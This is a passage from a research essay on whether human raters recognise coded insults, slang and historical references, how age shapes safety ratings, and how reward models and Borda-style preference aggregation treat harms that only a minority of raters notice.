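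Coded meanings also change. During the 1988 presidential election, a group supporting George Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man who committed rape while on leave from a prison sentence for murder. For a while his name worked as a coded appeal to White voters' fears, but it soon stopped working because critics openly pointed out the racism. A rater who learned dog whistles from an old list could miss the current ones, and the same problem arises with youth slang.

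### How often people and models recognize one

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) comes close to measuring how many coded insults ordinary raters miss. In the study, 62 Mechanical Turk workers made 720 judgments about 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. They correctly said whether one was present 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose its meaning correctly from a list 47.3% of the time.

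Raters in normal work would probably do worse, because these workers knew they were looking for dog whistles. The researchers had also checked the quality of their answers on sentences without one. The study is good evidence that knowledge gaps are common in a pool of workers that AI companies have used. It doesn't show who has the knowledge, because Kruk and colleagues had too few answers to compare communities and didn't test experts.

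The AI models of the time did better than the workers on the same sentences. Given a few examples, Google's Gemini correctly identified whether a dog whistle was present 86.7% of the time and got the meaning right 73.5% of the time.

However, people and models can fail to use information they have. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an older model, about the terms in their glossary. It gave the coded meaning in 8.5% of answers when they asked plainly, and in 54.3% when they explained what a dog whistle is and asked what the term "secretly" means. The explanation gave GPT-3 no new information about the individual terms. Some human raters may likewise know about an old accusation but fail to think of it while rating their hundredth chatbot response of the day. Reminding them to look for coded meanings might help as much as teaching them those meanings.

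Mendelsohn and colleagues also put coded terms into hateful sentences and ran them through Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic readers would find a text. The sentences got lower toxicity scores with the coded terms than with the ordinary names of the targeted groups. Google trained Perspective on people's labels, so the lower scores could reflect raters missing coded insults. But the tool would also learn to give these words low scores because most people use them innocently.

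Tests from 2026 still show mixed results. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best overall balance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. The title's example is a coded complaint about food, so the test is weak evidence of how well models recognize insults. Some of the models were also small, cheap versions, and stronger ones have come out since. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available moderation systems on hate speech in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling hateful posts from harmless ones that looked similar.

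Finding new coded terms is harder still. Sasse and colleagues tested how well several methods could use a few known dog whistles to find others in large collections of posts. Older methods scored only a few percent on a measure that combines the share of real terms found with the share of suggestions that were right. A method that used language models scored between 2 and 20 points higher. Developers therefore can't yet give raters a list of coded terms that will stay complete.

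### When a little knowledge causes false alarms

A list can also lead people to see insults that aren't there. Kruk and colleagues used GPT-4 to collect 16,550 coded uses of known dog whistles from Reddit and the US Congress. They gave it each term's coded meaning and asked which sentences used the term that way. When they checked 400 of its choices by hand, about 85% matched the meaning in Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary, and another 4% seemed to have a new coded meaning.

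Most of the remaining errors involved sentences that referred to the coded meaning without attacking anyone. In one, from 2001, Representative Cynthia McKinney reported fears that the United States would turn its campaign against terrorism into a war on Islam. GPT-4 had the information that "terrorist" can be a coded insult to Muslims, but it failed to detect that McKinney was criticizing the prejudice. A rater with the same list could easily make the same mistake.

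The glossary also contains terms that the targeted groups use themselves. "Baby mama" comes from African American English, and others later adopted it as a racist dog whistle. A rater who knows the glossary but not the dialect might flag a Black woman's ordinary remark about her family. Raters therefore need to know a term's harmless uses as well as its hateful one.

### Adding history to a classifier

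If historical knowledge helps people recognize coded insults, it might help software too. Halevy (2023), in *A Group-Specific Approach to NLP for Hate Speech Detection*, tried supplying it through a knowledge graph, a database that links related facts. The graph had 618 entries, taken from Wikipedia, on antisemitic events, people, publications, slurs and so on. When a tweet contained the name of an entry, the program added the entry's text in front of the tweet. If a tweet mentioned 1923, for example, it could add a description of Hitler's failed coup in Munich.

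Halevy tested two classifiers on 4,630 tweets, 380 of them labeled "antisemitic", and ran each classifier five times. The F1 scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine the share of antisemitic tweets that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Classifier | Average F1 without the facts | Average F1 with the facts | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical method | 0.321 | 0.336 | 3 of 5 |
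| DistilBERT, a small language model | 0.680 | 0.657 | 2 of 5 |

Halevy writes that performance can improve by 6% to 20%. That range matches the three runs in which the simpler classifier improved, but its average gain was only about 5%, and the better classifier got slightly worse. Halevy says the data is too limited for strong statistical conclusions. The examples of success are also puzzling, because in eight of the nine tweets that only the versions with added facts classified correctly, the program seems to have found nothing to add. Training on other tweets with added facts may have helped those versions, but they can't have used added facts about these eight.

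So the experiment is only weak evidence that historical facts help software detect antisemitism, and even weaker evidence about human raters. A person can judge whether a paragraph about 1923 is relevant to a tweet, remember it for the next tweet, or refuse to believe it, whereas logistic regression just counts its words. Halevy also scored the classifiers against other people's labels, so a classifier would have scored lower for catching a coded insult that those people had missed.

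## Age, generational memory and changing slang

Raters of different ages learned their history and slang at different times, so age is another possible stand-in for what they know. Suppose a chatbot writes a story set in a South African township, where neighbours promise an informer "a necklace". Many South Africans in their fifties would recognize a threat to kill him by setting fire to a tyre around his neck, as crowds did to suspected collaborators in the 1980s. A 20-year-old might miss the threat and take the necklace for a gift, but would probably be more likely than the older raters to notice a new insult from a video game.

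Raters' age clearly affects ratings in some safety datasets and has almost no effect in others. Studies that tested what people of different ages understand have mostly covered slang, not history.

### Three reasons age groups might differ

People may rate differently because of their stage of life. A parent of small children may be stricter about violence than she was at 20, and she may relax again when they leave home. Social scientists call this an age effect.

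Raters of different ages may also differ because of what happened while they were growing up. Someone who was a teenager under apartheid will still have that experience at 80. A lasting difference between people born at different times is called a cohort effect.

Raters of different ages may also differ in which words they hear every day. Teenagers know new slang because they spend time with people who use it. Their parents could learn it too, and today's teenagers will probably lose track of new slang when they stop spending time with teenagers.

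A single survey can't separate age effects from cohort effects, because everyone who is 60 in 2026 was born around 1966. Suppose harm scores rise by *a* points for each year of age and by *c* points for each later year of birth. In 2026, a person's expected score is

score = constant + a × age + c × (2026 − age)

which simplifies to

score = another constant + (a − c) × age

The survey can therefore be used to estimate only the difference between *a* and *c*. If scores rise by 0.02 points per year of age, people may become stricter as they age, or people born earlier may always have been stricter. Any number of mixtures of the two explanations would fit equally well.

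Repeating the survey years later helps, but it brings in period effects, which are changes that affect people of all ages at once. For example, news coverage of a massacre might make everybody more alert to jokes about it. Because birth year equals survey year minus age, researchers still have to assume something about the effect of age, period or birth year to estimate the other two.

Comparing ratings of particular items is more informative. If older and younger raters disagree about the necklace story but agree about other threats, it is unlikely that they disagree because people generally get stricter with age. If they agree once somebody explains the word, the younger raters probably just didn't know it.

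### What generations remember

The best-known study of generational memory is *Generations and Collective Memories* (1989), by the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott. In 1985 they asked about 1,400 Americans to name one or two national or world events or changes from the past 50 years that seemed especially important. Respondents most often named the Second World War and the Vietnam War. People tended to name events from their own teens and early twenties, so those who had been young in the 1940s were the most likely to name the Second World War, and those who had been young in the 1960s and early 1970s were the most likely to name Vietnam.

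This was a single survey, but stage of life can't easily explain the result, because different events were most popular at different ages. The study is good evidence that people give special weight to what happened in their youth. It is weaker evidence about whether they recognize the slang of that time, since someone can think the Vietnam War very important without knowing the insults that came out of it.

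Practically no rater personally remembers the Holocaust, since someone who was 15 when the Second World War ended is now about 96. Older raters, like younger ones, know about it from school, relatives, books and films.

Surveys often report that young people know alarmingly little about the Holocaust. In January 2025, the Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for Holocaust survivors, published a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of eight countries. In France, 46% of people aged 18 to 29 said they hadn't heard of the Holocaust or weren't sure whether they had. The figure was 15% in Romania, 14% in Austria and 12% in Germany. A sample of 1,000 adults probably includes fewer than 200 people under 30, so chance alone could move the French figure by seven or eight points either way.

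The way surveyors find young people can cause much larger errors. Many commercial surveys rely at least partly on opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questions online, usually for small rewards. Some members click through without reading, and they often claim to be young. In one opt-in survey by the Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. In December 2023, an opt-in poll for The Economist found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a panel it had recruited by sampling home addresses at random, only 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in older groups.

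The French figure should therefore be treated with caution unless the young people surveyed were a random sample. Pew's random samples from 2019 suggest a much smaller difference between age groups. About 45% of American adults knew that roughly six million Jews were killed, compared with 38% of teenagers aged 13 to 17. A developer who hired older raters for their knowledge of the Holocaust would still get many who didn't know the death toll.

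Rating projects often recruit from similar online marketplaces, so careless people who give a false age could distort these projects' comparisons between age groups too. Researchers usually try to remove careless raters, but a rater can pay attention and still lie about her age.

### Age in the safety datasets

Age made the clearest difference in DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people in the United States and India rated for safety. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, of whom 64 belonged to Generation Z, 73 were millennials and 117 were older. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe. Homan and colleagues estimated that each step up to an older group lowered the odds of rating a conversation as less safe by about a third. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite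 direction, but its table, figure and discussion all match the direction reported here.) The age difference was smaller among East Asian raters.

This is not what we would expect if older raters recognized more harms because they had lived through more history. But younger raters may know more about recent harms, or they may have a lower threshold for calling something unsafe.

The pattern reverses in one conversation, where a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Among the 104 Americans who rated it, 67% of those in Generation X or older called it unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z. With only about 40 people in the older group and 34 in the younger, chance could easily produce this difference. However, White raters flagged it least and were mostly in the oldest group, so the age gap among raters of the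 same race may have been larger.

Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters flagged this conversation more often than White raters (70% compared with 36%) because of generations of racist violence. That is plausible, but nobody asked the raters what they knew about lynching. Most lynchings happened before any of the raters were born, so any knowledge of them would have come from their families or schools.

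Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, studied the same 104 people's ratings of 350 conversations and found no significant grouping by age. They used a different measure, the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that members of a group agree with one another as much as with outsiders. The index was 0.97 for Generation Z, 1.05 for millennials and 0.98 for the oldest group. This is consistent with the finding that younger raters flag more, because young people could all be fairly strict and still disagree with one another about which conversations are unsafe.

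D3CODE, Prabhakaran and colleagues' comparison of offensiveness ratings across 21 countries, found that age mattered. Its index, which compares agreement within a group to agreement with everyone else, was slightly but significantly above 1 for people aged 18 to 30 and below 1 for those aged 30 to 50. It was highest, at 2.2, for raters over 50 in the region that includes China, Japan and Korea. Shared memory probably doesn't explain this, because older people in those countries lived through very different events. They also agreed only weakly with one another (0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their index was high mainly because they agreed even less with everyone else (0.06).

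Age made almost no difference to average harm scores for the AI-generated images in DIVE. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited equal numbers of raters aged 18 to 27, 28 to 43, and 44 or older. A randomly chosen rater from the youngest group has a 50.3% chance of giving a higher harm score than one from the oldest, with ties split evenly. This difference is statistically significant only because the study has about 32,000 responses. The equivalent figure is 55% for women compared with men and 57% for Black raters compared with White raters. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same data, reports average scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.96 out of 4 for the youngest, middle and oldest groups.

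Age mattered in combination with race. The group association index was 1.39 for the youngest Black raters and 1.30 for Black millennials, but only 1.06 for Black raters aged 44 or older. So younger Black raters shared a view of which images were harmful, while older ones mostly didn't. The younger raters' shared view could come from recent events, social media or similar values.

These datasets are also poorly suited to finding effects of memory, because they contain few old people. In Saakyan and colleagues' list of raters, the oldest age group, which begins at around 55, makes up 7% of PRISM and 2% (eight people) of CulturalFrames. DICES and DIVE put everyone from Generation X upwards into one group, so a 76-year-old who was a young adult during the Vietnam War counts as the same generation as a 46-year-old born after it. Wang and colleagues studied the DIVE raters' comments but didn't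 compare ages, because the relevant groups were too small or, for children, missing.

As with country, an average can hide a large difference on a few items. Most of the material in these datasets doesn't depend on remembering a particular event, so remembering one would rarely affect a rater's judgments.

### Slang that adults miss

Researchers have measured knowledge more directly for slang. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) tested how well people and AI models understood 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, which they define as people born from 2010 to 2024. One is "let him cook", which can be sincere encouragement or a way to mock someone who is about to fail. Another is "is it acoustic", which sounds like a question about a guitar but mocks someone as autistic.

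The table gives the percentage that each group got right:

| Group | Basic meaning | How context changes the meaning | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 18 parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| 12 professional moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Claude, the best of four AI models | 68% | 56% | 42% |

The moderators had experience with platforms for young people but did barely better than the parents. Both groups did much worse at judging safety than at understanding basic meaning. A glossary might not help much, because an adult may know roughly what "let him cook" means and still miss that a player is using it as an insult.

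But the young people helped to write the answer key. Mehta and Giunchiglia worked out what the expressions meant through discussions with 24 people aged 11 to 14, then scored answers against interpretations that young users had approved. Manisha Mehta was about to start ninth grade when she presented the paper, and 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’* reports that she recruited 24 of her friends to create the set of phrases. If the same friends then took the test, their 92% partly measures how well they agree with their own interpretations, and most groups of friends would outscore their parents on a test of their own slang.

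The groups also took different tests. The young people saw screenshots and explained the expressions in their own words, while the parents filled in an online questionnaire. The moderators judged cases focused on borderline uses, which were presumably harder. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for any of these groups, so we can't tell whether the young people were good at spotting insults or just more willing to call an expression risky.

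Even so, adults very likely know less of this slang than the children who use it. The size of that gap is much less certain, and some of the difference in safety scores may come from disagreement about what counts as a risk.

The models' scores are now mainly of historical interest. Mehta and Giunchiglia tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and versions of Claude and Gemini from the same period, and developers have since replaced them all. A newer model will have been trained on more recent slang. With web access, it can also look up an unfamiliar word, but looking up "let him cook" won't reveal whether a particular player is being sarcastic.

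Slang is a problem for preference data because its meanings change, while ratings reflect only the meanings that raters knew at the time. In one study, parents recognized only 31% of expressions less than three months old. Developers also can't easily hire 12-year-olds as raters, so even a pool of young adults may miss an insult that is common among children.

### What young people themselves find harmful

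Young people may also object to things that adults understand but consider harmless. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 sent in messages they had received online that they considered toxic and adults didn't. The researchers, all adults, kept the 1,794 that they themselves thought harmless. Each participant also judged 300 texts that adults had labelled harmless in existing datasets. The participants called 3,298 of these texts toxic, or about one in six if everybody judged all 300.

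Many of the paper's examples contain no slang, such as the remark "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not". An adult can understand every word and take it as a neutral observation, while a student who has just failed an exam hears an accusation. The participants were less likely to call a remark toxic if it came from a friend or relative than from a stranger. But when they did find a relative's remark toxic, they tended to think it more dangerous. This suggests that stage of life matters, because a 16-year-old depends on her parents in a way that most adult raters no longer do.

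The study can't show how much of the disagreement comes from age. Li and colleagues didn't ask a new group of adults to judge the same texts, and those adults would surely have called some of them toxic too. Among the study's participants, older ones were more likely than younger ones to call a text toxic, although only five people were under 16. In DICES, however, the youngest adults flagged the most content. Both findings could be true if people become more sensitive through their teens and less sensitive later, but the studies differed in their countries, texts and questions.

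More than half of the participants were 19 to 21, and they supplied 64% of the texts. Developers can hire people of that age, so they could collect much of this information without recruiting children.

The researchers also tested whether AI models could predict the young people's judgments. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o was right 61% of the time, not much better than the 57% scored by an older model that called nearly everything toxic. Telling GPT-4o that the readers were young helped only slightly. GLM-4, a Chinese model, improved from 64% to 73% after training on the participants' labels, which suggests their judgments follow a pattern that models can learn.

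### Testing whether memory matters

None of these safety-rating studies asked raters what they remembered, so they can't show that memories of particular events change how people rate AI outputs. The lynching conversation comes closest to showing this, but it is a single item, and the age difference in its ratings could be due to chance.

A study that measured this could work as follows:

1. Researchers choose events from different decades and write chatbot responses with a veiled reference to each. For South Africa, they might use the necklace killings of the 1980s and the police shooting of 34 striking miners at Marikana in 2012. They also write similar responses with no hidden meaning.
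2. They recruit South Africans from their twenties to their seventies, at random if possible.
3. The raters score each response and say what they think it refers to.
4. Only then do the researchers ask what each person remembers of the events and give a history quiz that includes some invented events. Asking earlier would give away what to look for.

If living through an event when young helps raters recognize references to it, people now in their fifties should recognize references to the necklace killings most often, and people in their early thirties should do the same for Marikana. If older people are just stricter, they should give higher harm scores to responses about both events and to the harmless responses.

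The quiz would help separate personal memory from knowledge. If 25-year-olds who have read about the necklace killings rate the story much as 55-year-olds who remember them do, a developer could hire anyone who knows the history, whatever their age. If the older group still gives higher scores, the memory itself may matter, or people may see violence differently at 55. Researchers could check which by repeating the study in 25 years, when the 55-year-olds will be people who were teenagers in 2012.

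## What training does with harms that few raters recognise

A rater who notices a harm that most others miss can affect the model only through training. Whether training steers the model away from that harm depends on how many raters noticed it and on what the other raters liked about the same response.

### An insult in the better-written response

In the earlier example of an insult that one rater in five understands, raters flagged a single response. Most preference data consists of comparisons, so suppose they now choose between two. Response A contains the insult but reads slightly better than response B. The 20% of raters who know the reference choose B 90% of the time. The others only see that A reads better, and choose B 30% of the time. B's share of the comparisons is then

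0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.42

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in scores that best fits a 42% win rate is

r(B) − r(A) = ln(0.42 / 0.58) ≈ −0.32

So the reward model gives the insulting response the higher score. The gap changes with the share of raters who know the reference:

| Share of raters who know the reference | B wins | r(B) − r(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.32 |
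| One third | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

Training favours the insult until a third of raters know the reference. That threshold depends on how much better A reads than B. If the other raters chose B only 10% of the time, half the pool would need to know the reference. If A and B read equally well, the other raters would split evenly, and any informed minority would be enough for B to win more often than A. With 20% informed, B would win 58% of the time and score 0.32 higher. One advantage of comparisons is that a minority can be enough, whereas the yes-or-no vote in the earlier example needed more than half the pool to know the reference.

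A real reward model learns from thousands of pairs of responses. It could learn a small penalty for the insult from pairs that are otherwise equal, and a larger bonus for good writing from the other pairs. A chatbot trained on its scores would then produce the insult mainly in responses that were better in other ways.

The effect on the chatbot also depends on how hard the developer trains it towards high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the ideal result:

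new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. Suppose the chatbot originally produced A and B equally often. After training, when it produces one of the two, that response is A 58% of the time if β is 1, 83% if β is 5, and 96% if β is 10. A can therefore almost completely replace B, even though it loses 42% of their comparisons.

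Taking a majority vote before training makes this worse. With five raters per vote, B would win only 35% of the votes, and the score gap would nearly double, to −0.61.

Comparisons also can't record an objection to something both responses share. If responses A and B contain the same insult, a historian of antisemitism still has to pick one, and her choice shows only which she preferred for other reasons. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. They used software to summarize how the paired responses differ in seven datasets. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, the differences were mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. In Community Alignment, whose creators asked one model for four responses with diverse values, the differences were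 more about content.

A developer could run such a check before paying any raters. But the software describes each dataset with only 32 features, so it would probably miss an insult that appears in a handful of pairs.

Movva and colleagues also found that datasets contradict one another. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbot responses, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. Developers often combine datasets like these without telling the reward model where each comparison came from.

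### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. Their examples include who the rater is and which instructions she followed. A rater's knowledge of a historical reference also fits the definition.

They imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The company trains the chatbot on their feedback, and it stops mentioning the grant. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

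Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when hidden context affects choices, standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this voting rule in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival below them on each ballot. The version for chatbot responses is the average share of raters who prefer a response to another one drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which runs roughly like this:

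1. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate.
2. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every other response.
3. So if one response has a higher actual average win rate than another, it must also have the higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any response. Real reward models are trained on limited data and must estimate the scores of responses that nobody has rated, so they only approximate a Borda count.

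The Borda winner between two responses is the one most raters prefer, but when there are three, a harmful response can win even if most raters recognise the harm. Suppose a user asks a history question. Response A answers warmly but includes the insult, B answers curtly, and C is warm but never answers. The 60% of raters who know the reference rank B first, A second and C last. The other 40% rank A first, C second and B last.

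| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm, contains the insult) | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B (curt) | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C (warm, no answer) | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

A gets the highest score, although 60% of raters saw the insult and preferred B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda counts, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other head-to-head. If the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training, B would come first because it beats both other options. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. Voting first helps in this example, where most raters know the reference, but hurts in the earlier one, where few do.

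The result also depends on which other responses the raters saw. Without C, B would beat A by 60% to 40%. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and that these near-copies can shift the scores of all the other responses.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If those who know the reference pretended to prefer C to A, A's average would fall to 40% and B would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can benefit from misreporting their preferences under Borda count.

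A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. It uses a response's place in each rater's ranking, so a response she finds slightly worse than the rest counts the same as one that horrifies her. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's users are high-income and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The average effect is

0.20 × 10 − 0.80 × 1 = 1.2

so mentioning the grant does more good than harm, but it still loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover these averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A developer who wants to know how much a response matters to people has to ask them something else.

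Even that might not help with a knowledge gap. If a developer asked how bad the insult was, raters who had missed it would say "not at all", and the average would still be too low.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should give each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version of this method, every response has an average score μ and a spread σ, and

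P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

The function Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a percentage, so a distance of 0 becomes 50% and a distance of 1 becomes 84%.

The spread matters most when a popular response is compared with a poor one. Suppose A scores 2 points higher on average than a poor response whose spread is 0.5. If A's spread is also 0.5, A should win 99.8% of the time. If A's spread is 2, it should win only 83%. So when a generally popular response keeps losing to poor ones, the reward model learns a wide spread for it. That could happen if a fifth of raters see an insult in it.

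The other version of the method estimates a probability for each of several fixed scores. This suits the insult better because the model can represent most people giving a high score and a few giving a very low one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's data, in which raters had chosen the more helpful response in about half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the rest. They didn't give the reward models labels showing which criterion raters had used in each comparison. They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

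| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

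In the "cautious" rows, each response is judged by a low score, with only 1% of its range below it. Learning a range of scores didn't reduce the jailbreak rate by itself, but judging responses by the low end of that range did, with little loss of helpfulness.

The spread also helped to reveal that the helpfulness and harmlessness data had been mixed. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores came from the responses rather than from hidden context. In the simpler version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for both together.

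This is good evidence that the method can detect a large disagreement that nobody recorded. Anthropic's two instructions each applied to about half of the data and often conflicted. An insult that one rater in five knows, and that appears in a few responses out of thousands, would be much harder to detect.

Judging responses by their lowest scores also gives any small group a near veto, whether its members are historians who recognize an old accusation or people who object to any mention of homosexuality. The reward model cannot tell these groups apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They encourage developers to read the responses whose scores are widely spread. This seems the best way to use the method to find knowledge gaps, since developers could then ask the raters what they saw.

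### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models on ratings from different groups and compared the results. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The researchers generated the responses with a model that had no safety training, and sometimes told it to answer, for example, "as someone who believes in patriarchy".

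The raters disagreed on 85% of the responses. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White raters', but the two groups didn't differ clearly on toxicity. Raters in Germany and the United States showed no statistically significant difference on any of the five questions. The study covered only these two countries, both wealthy and Western, so this result is weak evidence about how country affects ratings in general.

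The researchers then fine-tuned seven small models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, using Direct Preference Optimization. They trained separate versions on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to score the results:

- Versions trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 3.4 percentage points.
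- Versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.
- Versions trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.7 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black raters' ratings.

So the choice of raters can change a model, at least slightly. It is harder to say whether one group's ratings produced a better model. Black and conservative raters had seen more emotional awareness in the original responses, so their standard for it may differ from the one reflected in GPT-4o-mini's scores. If so, a model trained to meet their standard would score lower for meeting it. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but this doesn't show whose standard the scores reflect.

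Raters within each group also disagreed with one another. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. It ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 for both women and men. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned a compromise among women who often disagreed.

In another experiment, the researchers kept all the raters and changed how they combined the toxicity ratings. Toxicity here runs from 0 to 1.

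| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Kept only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. They may be right, but keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels to learn from. Averaging is the fairer comparison with voting, because both leave one label per response, and averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

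The majority vote was also unusually weak. Each response had about three raters choosing among five options, so there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This may be why voting did little better than a single rater's answer. A lone objection still affects an average, since ratings of 1, 1 and 5 average to 2.3, while a majority vote gives 1. These results are a good reason not to use majority votes with three raters and a five-point scale.

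These results are much weaker evidence about raters' knowledge. The researchers grouped raters by identity and did not ask what the raters knew. Many of the prompts, such as "Why are Australian women so aggressive and stupid?", needed little background to judge. GPT-4o-mini could also have missed a coded insult as easily as a rater. If it did, a model that had learned to avoid the insult would not have scored any better on this test.

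### Two dates for Malaysia's independence

Combining ratings can also discard good answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot asked about Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If most raters come from the former Malaya, they may choose "1957" and think little about 1963, which matters a great deal in Sabah and Sarawak.

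The researchers asked 20 Malaysians whether AI responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. The prompts came from topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as whether to use Malay at a private company. For each prompt, three participants judged one response from each of three AI models. They could accept any number of the responses and had to give reasons.

In 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three people accepted more than one response. Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single winner would discard the others, even though a majority supported them. One of their examples is a response that explained the tension between Malay as the national language and how private companies communicate.

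Chance alone could produce a figure close to 79%. The participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted 65% of responses at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The written reasons, however, suggest that people weren't choosing at random.

Chua and colleagues also found that one set of responses won 57 prompts and another won 36, although the second set had more acceptances overall. But the top responses tied on 44 prompts, so the number of wins depended heavily on how the researchers broke ties.

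They didn't train a model, and training can leave more than one response in use. Under the formula from Halpern and colleagues, training doesn't change the relative frequency of two responses with equal scores. "1963" would mostly disappear only if it scored lower and the developer trained hard. That could easily happen if raters had to choose between the dates, because a rater who accepts both would still have to reject one. Letting raters accept several responses would avoid this, but a rater who has never heard of the 1963 agreement may still reject that date as a mistake.

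### Knowing something and not using it

A chatbot that goes along with the remark "You know which families really run the banks" may never have learned about the old accusation that Jewish families control banking, or it may be able to explain the accusation in detail but fail to connect it with the remark. Training on ratings from people who missed the insult could easily produce the second kind of chatbot, because this training changes which responses the model produces without necessarily removing what it learned from its original training text.

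In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) looked for information that models contain but don't output. They gave 26 models 864 survey questions about values and opinions in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with 1.53 million responses from people there. They focused mainly on 29 questions about subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance.

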